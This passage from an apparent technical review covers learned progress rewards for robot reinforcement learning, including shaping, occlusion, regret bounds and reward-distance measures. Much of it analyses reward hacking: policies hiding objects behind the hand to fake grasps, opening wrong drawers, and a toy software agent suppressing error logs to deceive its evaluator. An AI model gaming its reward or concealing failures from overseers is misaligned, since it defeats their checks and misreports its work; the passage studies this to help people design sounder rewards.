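Hounwanou and colleagues' numerical check shows how this error can go unnoticed. They use three states in a row, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the last state, which ends the episode. The only alternative to moving forward gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy falls from 0.90 to 0.71. Setting only the goal's potential to 0 would have given −0.10, so the difference of 0.81 is the goal's potential discounted over two steps.

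The optimal policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. However, their proposition allows any bounded potential, and a potential of −2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would be a counterexample, because shuttling between the first two states forever would be worth −0.47, more than the −0.72 for finishing.

### Potentials that change during training

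Many systems keep improving the progress model while the robot learns. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to this case. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The reward for arriving in a state uses the state's potential at that time, and the reward for the next departure subtracts the same value. If an update raises the potential of holding a block from 0.6 to 0.9 before the robot leaves that state, the code should still subtract 0.6.

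Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own weights or stored data, the guarantee applies to a much larger system that includes the learner, and doesn't ensure that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. If the potential depends only on the time step, the guarantee applies to the original task with a clock added. A simple precaution is to update the progress model only between episodes, so that each episode has one fixed potential. Nie and colleagues go further and freeze the model throughout policy training.

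A less obvious problem arises when stored data mixes rewards from different versions of the model. To save robot time, many algorithms keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from each one repeatedly. Suppose an early version of the model scored position A at 0.2 and position B at 0.8, and a later version scores both at 0.5. The buffer holds a move from A to B with its early reward, 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.56, and a move from B to A with its later reward, 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025. A learner that uses both rewards gains about 0.54 per round trip between A and B, although the same trip would lose reward under either version alone.

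Recomputing only the arrival score of a stored step, and not its departure score, also breaks the cancellation. Bahrpeyma's safer alternative is to recompute both scores of every stored step with the current model, and Müller and Kudenko do this after each update. At any moment, the learner is then solving an ordinary shaped problem with the right optimal policies. But each update changes the problem, and the learner's old estimates no longer fit the new rewards. The theorem does not cover how well a neural network adapts to this. Recomputation also takes a lot of computation with a large model, and Tan and colleagues describe their model's running time as a possible bottleneck.

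### Scores that depend on the past

In the theorem, the potential depends only on the state, but many learned scores also depend on how the robot got there. Tan and colleagues, for example, average three estimates. One compares the current view with the start, another compares it with the goal, and the third adds the latest change to the previous averaged score. The same view can therefore get different scores on different attempts.

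The episode's total still cancels, because the code adds each score and later subtracts the same number. But many robot learners estimate the future return from each observation, and they update that estimate from the estimate for the next observation rather than from the episode's total. Suppose a block held over the tower scores 0.9 after a smooth approach and 0.6 after a jerky one, the images are identical, and both approaches are equally common. The learner has one estimate for that image, so it deducts the average score, 0.75, in both cases. Before discounting, the smooth approach keeps an unearned 0.15 and the jerky one loses 0.15, although the task reward favours neither.

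Bahrpeyma notes that in such cases the guarantee holds only if the state includes the missing information. In practice, the learner should receive the running score as an extra input.

### Why learning can still be very slow

Even when the code meets every condition, a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, as Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge.

The reason is that shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial value estimates. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use this equivalence to explain why good progress code, written by a language model, speeds up training. It also explains why bad progress code can slow it. Suppose the potential is 0.9 for a jammed grip from which nothing more can happen, and 0.1 for the position from which the robot could build the tower. In the equivalent unshaped learner,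 the jammed grip starts with an estimated value of 0.9. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence, and γ = 0.95, each step in the jam multiplies that estimate by 0.995. Ignoring time limits, the robot needs about 440 such steps before the estimate for this one state falls to 0.1, or about 2,200 if γ = 0.99.

The experimental results are better than this calculation suggests. In Müller and Kudenko's test with an artificial labeller, runs with mostly wrong labels tended to do worse than unshaped runs early in training, but they later overtook them, possibly because even a misleading potential made the robot explore more. The labels themselves clearly sped up learning once they were about 60% accurate.

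Nie and colleagues report less encouraging results on a suite of ten simulated tasks. Within 200,000 training steps, the success rate reached 66.4% with the completion reward alone, 64.0% with Tan and colleagues' progress model, and 56.4% with Liang and colleagues' model. The first model's shortfall is within the spread between runs, but the second's is harder to attribute to that spread. Nie and colleagues' own model reached 76.3%, so a progress model can help on these tasks. However, a team that uses one and stops training after a fixed budget could still end up with a worse policy than if it had used the completion reward alone.

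Details that make no difference in theory can also affect how fast an agent learns. Bahrpeyma mentions a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pixels* that it is hard for the learner to credit partial success even when the potential is accurate. Because the shaping rewards cancel, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never grasped it. Their remedy divides progress into levels and records each level the robot reaches, so that a late failure does not erase earlier achievements.

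They say that this addition preserves the optimal policies, but lasting credit for failed attempts is hard to reconcile with a fully general guarantee. Suppose a robot can either reliably reach a milestone and then always fail, or take a route that skips the milestone and completes the task 5% of the time. If the milestone leaves a lasting credit of 0.1, the robot should choose certain failure. So either the credit must disappear by the end of the episode, or the guarantee holds only under extra conditions. A 2024 construction by Forbes and colleagues, which Bahrpeyma describes, allows bonuses that depend on the past, but explicitly requires that they be cancelled in full by the end of the episode and that no step's correction depend on later bonuses.

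### When the progress model also judges success

Errors in a learned success test do not cancel as errors in the potential can. Tan and colleagues give their robots the completion reward when the progress model's score reaches 0.95, because they wanted to train without continuous human monitoring. Their proof shows that shaping preserves the optimal policies for this score-based reward. If some pose scores 0.95 while the task is unfinished, a policy that goes straight to that pose may be optimal, and correct shaping will keep it optimal.

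Suppose the stacking robot starts at a score of 0.2 and can reach a pose that the model always scores at 0.96, although the block is not on the tower. The pose takes two steps. Really placing the block takes three and works 80% of the time, and the model recognises failed placements correctly. With γ = 0.95, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Learned success test alone | With shaping added | Real completion |
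|---|---|---|---|
| Fake success, certain at step 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Real placement, 80% chance at step 3 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The fake is worth 0.23 more than a real placement, with or without shaping. Even a real placement that never failed would be worth only 0.90, less than the fake, because the fake takes one step fewer. Shaping may also help the robot find the fake. When one model supplies both the potential and the success test, any pose that passes the test also has a high potential, so the shaping rewards guide the robot towards it.

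Random noise is also more dangerous in the success test than in the potential. It averages out in a sum, but a threshold responds only to readings that are too high. Suppose a robot hovers at a true score of 0.9, the success threshold is 0.95, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 5% of the readings will reach the threshold. With no time limit, waiting for one of them is worth about 0.50, so the robot should attempt the last move only if its chance of success is above 50%. The success test therefore restores the incentive to hover that the potential form had removed.

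Tan and colleagues tested how well their model judges completion. It sorted 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk into successes, partial successes and failures, and was right 92.8% of the time. But the test counted an attempt as a success only if the model's readings ended above 0.8 and averaged more than 0.6 over the last third of the attempt, whereas in training a single reading of 0.95 triggers the reward. If one reading in 200 wrongly reached 0.95, and the errors were independent, 39% of unsuccessful 100-step attempts would still trigger the reward. The recorded attempts were also a fixed set, whereas training can push a policy towards whatever passes the test.

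Their trained robots nevertheless completed nearly all real attempts, so fake successes cannot have dominated training. It probably helped that training took only about 150 episodes, that a person stepped in to correct unsafe actions, and that the learning objective also rewarded imitation of human demonstrations. A longer and less supervised run would give the policy more chances to find a pose that passes the test without completing the task.

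Other methods take the completion reward from outside the progress model. Müller and Kudenko take theirs from the simulator, which is why their robot could learn to open a door even when every label was wrong. If the same labels had been used to judge when the door was open, the robot would have learned something else. The methods of Xu and colleagues and of Nie and colleagues also rely on a completion reward from the environment. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem relative to a bonus for meeting the success conditions, so their guarantee depends on how good those conditions are.

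On a physical robot, even an "environment reward" depends on something that detects success. Tan and colleagues describe using a trained success classifier as common practice in real-world reinforcement learning. Such a classifier can also produce false positives, though its errors need not coincide with those of the potential.

A designer with limited time should therefore put more of it into the success test than into the potential. The potential has to score every step, but its scores can be rough. The success test can run once, at the end of an attempt, so there is time for a slower check, such as moving the arm aside and taking another picture, reading a force sensor or asking a person.

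## How occlusion and other perception errors produce confident false progress

A robot's own hand often blocks the camera's view of the result, so moving the arm aside before judging an attempt helps. When the gripper tries to grasp a block, a camera facing it may show only the gripper. The image is the same whether the block is between the fingers or still on the table, so a model scoring the image must give both cases the same score.

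Earlier frames do not always reveal what an occlusion hides. A video model can use them to determine that the block was on the table before the hand covered it, but the grasp succeeds or fails behind the hand, where no frame shows it. Some facts never appear on camera. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the examples of excessive force and help from outside the frame, and notes that a policy may make a cup look clean without cleaning it.

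### How a hidden fact becomes a high score

A progress model has to output a number even when the image leaves the question open. Suppose progress is 0.2 with the gripper at the block and 0.5 with the block lifted, and the model has learned mostly from videos of successful robots. In 95% of the training frames in which the hand covers the block, the robot has in fact lifted it. A model trained to minimise squared error will output the average progress for such frames,

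0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485,

which is almost the same as its score for a lifted block in full view.

That is the best possible answer for the training videos. Now suppose a robot with a nearly untrained policy moves its hand in front of the block, and has lifted the block in only 5% of the frames that look like this. The true average progress in these frames is 0.215, so the model overstates progress by 0.27. The model can't detect this error from the image, because the frames look the same as those in the training videos and only the probability of a real grasp behind the hand has changed.

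A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has evidence of progress, even if the score is a success probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated on its training data, an output of 0.95 means only that 95% of similar training images came from successes. The image may show the result, or the people who recorded the demonstrations may have rarely failed. To tell these apart, a designer would need a separate output for how much of the evidence needed to judge success is visible.

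### Why training makes the hidden view more common

An error on a rare image would matter little if the image stayed rare, but training changes how often the robot produces it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula to predict the change. Suppose training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy then produces each possible attempt τ with a probability proportional to

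π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where π₀(τ) is the attempt's probability under the starting policy and r(τ) is its learned reward. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. When β is large, a type of behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to score higher than real success.

Suppose a robot that should lift a block starts with the following mix of outcomes.

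| Outcome | Learned reward | Share before training | Share after training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lift in full view | 0.9 | 5% | 40% |
| No lift, hand covers the block | 0.8 | 10% | 48% |
| Other failures | 0.1 | 85% | 12% |

False lifts have become the most common outcome, even though the model scores them below real ones. Both kinds of lift increased by replacing the many failures that scored 0.1. Real success rises from 5% to 40%, so someone who watches only the success rate will think training is going well.

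In this example, much stronger optimisation would eventually favour real lifts, which would make up 99% of attempts at β = 0.02. This holds only if the model can distinguish real lifts from false ones. If the hand also covers the block in every real lift, the two look identical and both score 0.8. The ratio of real to false lifts then stays at one to two however strong the optimisation is. The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each attempt separately. In practice, a learner may settle on covering the block because that is easier to discover than grasping it.

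Luo and colleagues measured such a rise with Robometer, the progress model trained on more than a million robot recordings. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. Robometer's score depended on whether a drawer opened but little on which drawer the instruction named, even though nothing blocked the view. On the starting policy's attempts, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts.

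Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Another learned model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

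The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, in 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with the completion signal in 10.0%, and those trained with Robometer in 24.2%. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for full training runs, because training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed. But the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in this case, and it applies to any error that makes a failure look like progress, including occlusion.

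### The simulated hand of 2017

The best-known case of occlusion involved human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a model learned a reward that fit their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. The method worked well for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip, which a simulated figure learned from about 900 choices.

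OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, attributes the failure to the single camera angle from which people watched the robot. The flat picture did not show whether the hand was around the object or in front of it.

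The method kept collecting new comparisons during training, choosing clips on which the reward model was least certain. This didn't help, presumably because people watching from the same angle kept making the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem without more capable judges by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to see.

The policy could have learned this movement without planning to trick people. Some early attempts probably put the hand in front of the object by chance, people preferred those clips, and training made the movement more frequent.

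### Learning from an evaluator who sees only part of the state

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of failure into a theory. Their evaluator receives an observation o instead of the full sequence of states s, and holds a belief B(s | o) about which states could have produced it. If G(s) is the true return, the evaluator judges an attempt by its expected return under that belief:

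G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over all s′, where o is what the evaluator sees of s.

If the state fully determines the observation, standard preference learning provably recovers G_obs up to a constant. A policy trained to the optimum then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than J, the average true return.

Suppose a lifted block is worth 1 and anything else 0. The robot can either try to grasp the block in full view, which works 40% of the time, or hold its hand in front of the block without grasping. When the hand hides the block, the evaluator assigns a 70% probability to the robot having lifted it.

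| Behaviour | Apparent return J_obs | True return J | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp in full view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cover the block | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Training on this evaluator's judgements favours covering the block. The same would happen with any evaluator who gives a covered block more than a 40% chance of being lifted, because an honest attempt works only 40% of the time. Early in training, honest attempts work much less often. If the robot can grasp the block only 2% of the time, even an evaluator who gives a covered block a 5% chance of being lifted will reward covering it more than trying to grasp it. Mild scepticism is therefore not enough to stop a policy that can't yet do the task from learning to cover the block.

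Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which they define as the learned policy having a higher apparent return and a larger average overestimate than a truly optimal policy. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also define an opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true return to avoid being underestimated. For example, a robot might grasp the block properly and then waste time turning it towards the camera because the evaluator underrates anything hidden behind the hand.

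By their main theorem, at least one of these faults must appear whenever the learned policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and the truly optimal policy used for comparison is not optimal for J_obs. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate smaller, which is overjustification, or both.

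The theorem concerns people who compare attempts, but a progress model that outputs an average over its training data makes the same kind of calculation. It estimates what is behind the hand from how often that view accompanied success in the data. The problem depends on this estimate staying fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. In the example, such an evaluator would know that this robot never lifts the block it covers, and would give covering a value of 0.

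### When correcting for the belief is not enough

If the evaluator's beliefs are known, a designer can try to infer the true return from biased judgements. Lang and colleagues tested this in a toy setting where a software agent installs packages and can suppress error messages, and the evaluator reads only a log. An empty log may mean that the agent never tried an installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who usually assumes the harmless explanation teaches the agent to suppress errors. In their experiments, the agent switched between suppression and ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

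Across four test cases, ordinary preference learning never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the remaining case the agent still hid errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not it suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with suppressed errors fits those choices perfectly, and a policy trained on it will suppress errors.

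Reward functions that fit an evaluator's partial view equally well can have different optimal policies, including harmful ones. More judgements from the same viewpoint cannot show which reward function is right. In potential-based shaping, by contrast, the choice of potential never changes the optimal policies.

### SOLE-R1

The most detailed evidence on how camera-based rewards fail in training comes from SOLE-R1, a video-reasoning model that Schroeder and colleagues released in March 2026 and used as a robot's only source of reward. They designed it partly to resist false progress.

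SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the written goal, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. A mistake in the previous estimate could carry over into the next score, so the researchers sometimes left that estimate out during training.

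The robot-specific training data were 1.2 million written explanations with progress scores, taken from 41,000 videos. In simulation, the researchers inserted random actions into good demonstrations to produce real failures and recoveries. They calculated progress there from the distances between gripper, object and goal. They had no such distances for real videos, so they measured progress by time and played short segments backwards to create apparent setbacks. They trained the model first to imitate the explanations and scores, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

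The main test covered 40 tasks, including lifting a can, opening a window and inserting a pipe. Of these, 34 were in four simulators and six were on a real robot arm. Each robot started from random behaviour and trained without demonstrations or any true reward or success signal. The researchers used the true success conditions only to evaluate the results.

Robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini, the strongest general-purpose models in the comparison. Specialised progress models without written reasoning had almost no success outside the Meta-World simulator, where Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% on four tasks.

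The test counted an attempt as successful if it met the condition at any moment, so a robot that lifted a can and immediately dropped it succeeded. SOLE-R1 received images from a fixed external camera and from the robot's wrist, while the general models received only the external images. Schroeder and colleagues had first tried several arrangements on ten simple tasks and found that wrist images made the general models worse. On the real robot, they scored every frame with SOLE-R1 but only half the frames with the slower general models. These choices were reasonable, but they mean the test compares complete reward systems and doesn't isolate the effect of SOLE-R1's training.

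### False progress and missing progress

To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two quantities for each task. *Perceived success* is the model's highest progress estimate in each attempt, averaged over attempts. *True success* is the same average, calculated from the simulator's or experimenter's measure instead. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward was probably too weak or noisy for the robot to learn from.

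Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking, in which the policies reliably produced high progress scores while true success stayed near zero. With SOLE-R1, progress scores and true success were both low in most failed tasks, so the scores usually reflected the robot's failure but gave it too little guidance.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main cause. The table gives each cause's share of a model's reviewed failures.

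| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the available views | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Hallucinated success means the model reported success when the images contradicted it. The general models sometimes mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for one the robot had lifted, or a gripper near an object for one holding it. Policies then learned to arrange the scene to produce these errors. The 2017 failure was the same, except that the judge was a human instead of a vision-language model.

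The percentages are shares of failures, not of all attempts. The categories also overlap, since an object hidden by the gripper could count as an unclear state or as hallucinated success, depending on the model's output. The difference between SOLE-R1's 9% and the 35–42% it is compared with is large, but the researchers sorted a modest number of attempts themselves.

SOLE-R1's most common problem was missing real progress. It can miss a latch releasing or a button clicking because the event may happen between two queries to the model and barely change the image. In cluttered scenes, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score when it was unclear whether the gripper held an object. That made it harder to exploit, but a robot received almost no reward for a real grasp in these cases. Some robots kept hovering near an object or tapping a handle while the score stayed low.

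When a successful grasp and a missed one can produce the same image, some error in the reward is unavoidable. A high score rewards the miss, a low score fails to reward the grasp, and a score in between partly does both. Which error does more harm depends on the task and on how training uses the reward. A better reward model can improve the score it gives such images, but only more information, for example from a second camera, can separate the two cases.

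### Training without genuine failures

Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed and repeated the robot experiments. The most relevant version was trained without the failures that random actions produced in simulation. Its training still included videos with segments played backwards, so it had learned that progress can fall.

Reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near the target, to line objects up without completing the task, and to hide their failures from the camera. This is probably because a reversed demonstration contains only images from a successful attempt. It can show a robot putting a block back, but not a hand that has closed on nothing beside the block. The model therefore has no examples of failures that look promising to the camera, so in the earlier calculation its average for such a view stays close to the score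 for success.

The original data was designed to cover such cases. For lifting tasks, the simulated failures were spread evenly over four stages: approaching the object, reaching it, making contact and picking it up. A robot that touches an object without gripping it looks much like one with a firm grasp, so late failures of this kind are particularly useful.

Removing general training in spatial relations and in comparing images also increased reward hacking, and when objects were partly hidden, the model again detected grasps that had not happened. Removing the written explanations mainly made scores flatter and noisier and delayed the model's response to small but important changes such as fingers closing. In these experiments, the explanations mostly helped the model detect real progress, while the failed attempts and the spatial training did more to prevent false progress.

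### Newer models with the deciding view missing

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are no longer current, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems in November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and SOLE-R1. This team, which is different from the one that built Robometer, used 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled each camera view by whether it showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views were not fully sufficient.

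One test used attempts recorded by several cameras. Each model classified progress as rising or falling from one moment to the next, and the test compared its scores on views that showed enough to tell with its scores on views that did not. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to rises and falls.

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
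| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Nearly every model did worse with the reduced view. SOLE-R1 did not, but this is weak evidence that it handles occlusion well. Progress rises in nine out of ten benchmark steps, so a program that always answered "rising" would score about 0.47, and SOLE-R1 scored only slightly above that with either view. Its designers built it for two views, and it scored higher when it had both.

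Some views showed nothing of the task. When Liang, Lin and colleagues gave the models two moments at a time, most still reported progress on these views, almost as often as the program that always answers "rising". General-purpose models that received the whole video kept their scores nearly constant. The benchmark counts a constant score as an error, but it is the safer response for a reward based on changes in progress, because the robot earns nothing when the view doesn't show the task. A team that uses one of these models as a reward should therefore test it with the exact form of question they will ask in training.

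These were recorded attempts by robots that had not trained against the tested models. The results show that current models still report progress without evidence, but they don't measure how often a policy would learn to exploit this. None of the systems, as tested, could answer that a view was insufficient. The closest option that Liang, Lin and colleagues found is ProgressLM, a progress model that can reply that a question is unanswerable, but it does so when the images don't match its reference demonstration, which is a different problem from a hand hiding the block.

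## How much a reward error costs the trained policy

A progress model's error rate on recorded attempts does not determine how badly a robot trained on its scores will perform. The usual measure of the shortfall is *regret*, the best policy's true return minus the trained policy's. If completion is worth 1, and the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the trained policy 60%, the regret is 0.3 before discounting.

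### The worst-case bound

Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε at every step. Over a long episode, the discounted errors add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ),

so the learned return of any policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true return. This is the reward part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives in full.

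Now suppose training finds the policy with the highest learned return. In the worst case, the learned reward understates the return of the truly best policy by ε/(1 − γ) and overstates the return of the trained policy by the same amount. The trained policy still has the higher learned return, so its true return can fall short by at most the sum of the two errors:

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. If success is worth 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require a reward accurate to within 0.0005 at every step. In the earlier example of a block hidden behind the hand, the model overstated progress by 0.27.

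Errors as small as 0.01 can do this much harm. A robot that does nothing and wrongly receives 0.01 at every step collects 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 if the episode never ends. Finishing the task on the twentieth step is worth 0.99¹⁹, or 0.83, so the robot earns more by waiting forever. A limit of 20 steps would reduce the bound to 0.36. But ε is the largest error on any step, so a success test that wrongly fires even once raises it to at least 1.

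### Why a low average error is even less reassuring

Tests of a reward model usually report its average error, which can be tiny even when its worst error is large. Suppose the test data contain a thousand kinds of behaviour in equal amounts. The model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives a 1 to the last, which achieves nothing and should get a 0. Its average error is 0.001. If the best method that really does the task succeeds 90% of the time and the policy learns the misjudged behaviour instead, the regret is 0.9. A test set of 500 attempts drawn at random from these behaviours would have a 61% chance of containing no example of the misjudged one.

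The missing quantity is how much more often the new policy does something than the test data show it. Call the largest such ratio C. Then

average error under the new policy ≤ C × average error on the test data.

In the example C is 1,000, which allows an average error of 1. For longer tasks, the same reasoning gives

regret ≤ (C₁ + C₂) × δ/(1 − γ),

where δ is the average size of the error per step on the test data, C₁ is the ratio for the best policy and C₂ the ratio for the trained one. Good demonstrations keep C₁ small. Nobody knows C₂ before training, and it is infinite if the robot finds a behaviour that the test data lack.

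In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained vision-language models to detect when an agent had followed a written instruction. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, one model was right 98% of the time when it reported success on test data. Yet an agent that received this model's scores as an extra reward reached a game score of 9.4, compared with 16.8 for the same learning algorithm without them. The instructions may explain part of the drop in score, because they prescribed a fixed route to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when zombies attack.

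### Errors that cost nothing

The worst-case bound also treats harmless differences as errors. In the first stacking example, potential-based shaping changed individual rewards by as much as 0.8 without changing which policy was best, yet with γ = 0.9 the bound would allow a regret of 16. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is equally harmless, so a useful measure of reward error should be unaffected by either change.

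Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed such a measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward function R into a standard form:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E takes the average over them. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term changes by that amount and the average changes by exactly the opposite amount, so R̄ stays the same. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

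D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16C‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. C is again a coverage ratio, this time between the transitions that the two optimal policies make and those in the chosen collection. Distribution shift is therefore still in the bound. The bound is also very loose. Even with C = 10, ‖R‖₂ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it only drops below 1 when the correlation exceeds 0.999999.

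EPIC is more useful for ranking reward models than for guaranteeing that one is safe. Gleave and colleagues report that it predicted how well the trained policies performed. But EPIC compares the learned reward with a reference, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting a large group that agrees, which works only if the rewards in that group don't have the same errors.

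Another difficulty is that EPIC pairs states at random. For the stacking robot, it would include a jump from loose blocks to a finished tower in one step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the transitions that actually occur instead. One of their standard forms is

R̄(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that follows action a in the real environment, and V is the expected return under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This removes potential shaping. It also removes changes that average out over chance outcomes, as in the earlier example of pushing the tower. Dividing each standardised reward by its size removes differences of scale, and the STARC distance d is the distance between the results.

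The guarantee covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours or is indifferent to, so it still applies if training stops before reaching an optimum. Such a change lowers the true return by at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound with a smaller constant, which means that some change of this kind does cause a loss in proportion to d. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

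EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. A policy can therefore lose most of the possible improvement in return even when the EPIC distance is small. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

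These results do not yet give a practical test for a camera-based reward. The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and their constants depend on the environment. On a simulated arm with continuous movement, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance was 0. They think sampling noise, which can only raise the estimate, caused the error. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, wrong target and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too inaccurate to certify any of them.

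### When is a reward hackable?

A reward that ranks policies in the right order is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that there is little room for a reward to miss details and still be safe. The paper defines a learned reward and a true reward as *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

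In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the learned reward includes the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another that is worth more. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the attic is worth half as much.

The first of these rewards is safe only because the robot has a short list of fixed policies, and it stops being safe if the robot can choose among them at random. Suppose the best policy has a return of 1 and the worst a return of 0 under both the learned and true rewards, while a third policy has a true return of 0.6 and a learned return of 0.7. If the robot picks the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst otherwise, its expected return is 0.65 under both rewards. Switching from this mixture to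 the third policy raises the learned return by 0.05 but lowers the true return by 0.05.

Any disagreement about the third policy, however small, would allow a similar construction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove a general version for policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The only unhackable pairs of rewards are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the learned reward does not remove the problem.

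Practically every learned progress reward is hackable, so the label is a poor way to choose between them. It applies equally whether the possible loss is 0.05 or everything, and whether or not training would ever make the harmful switch between policies. The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

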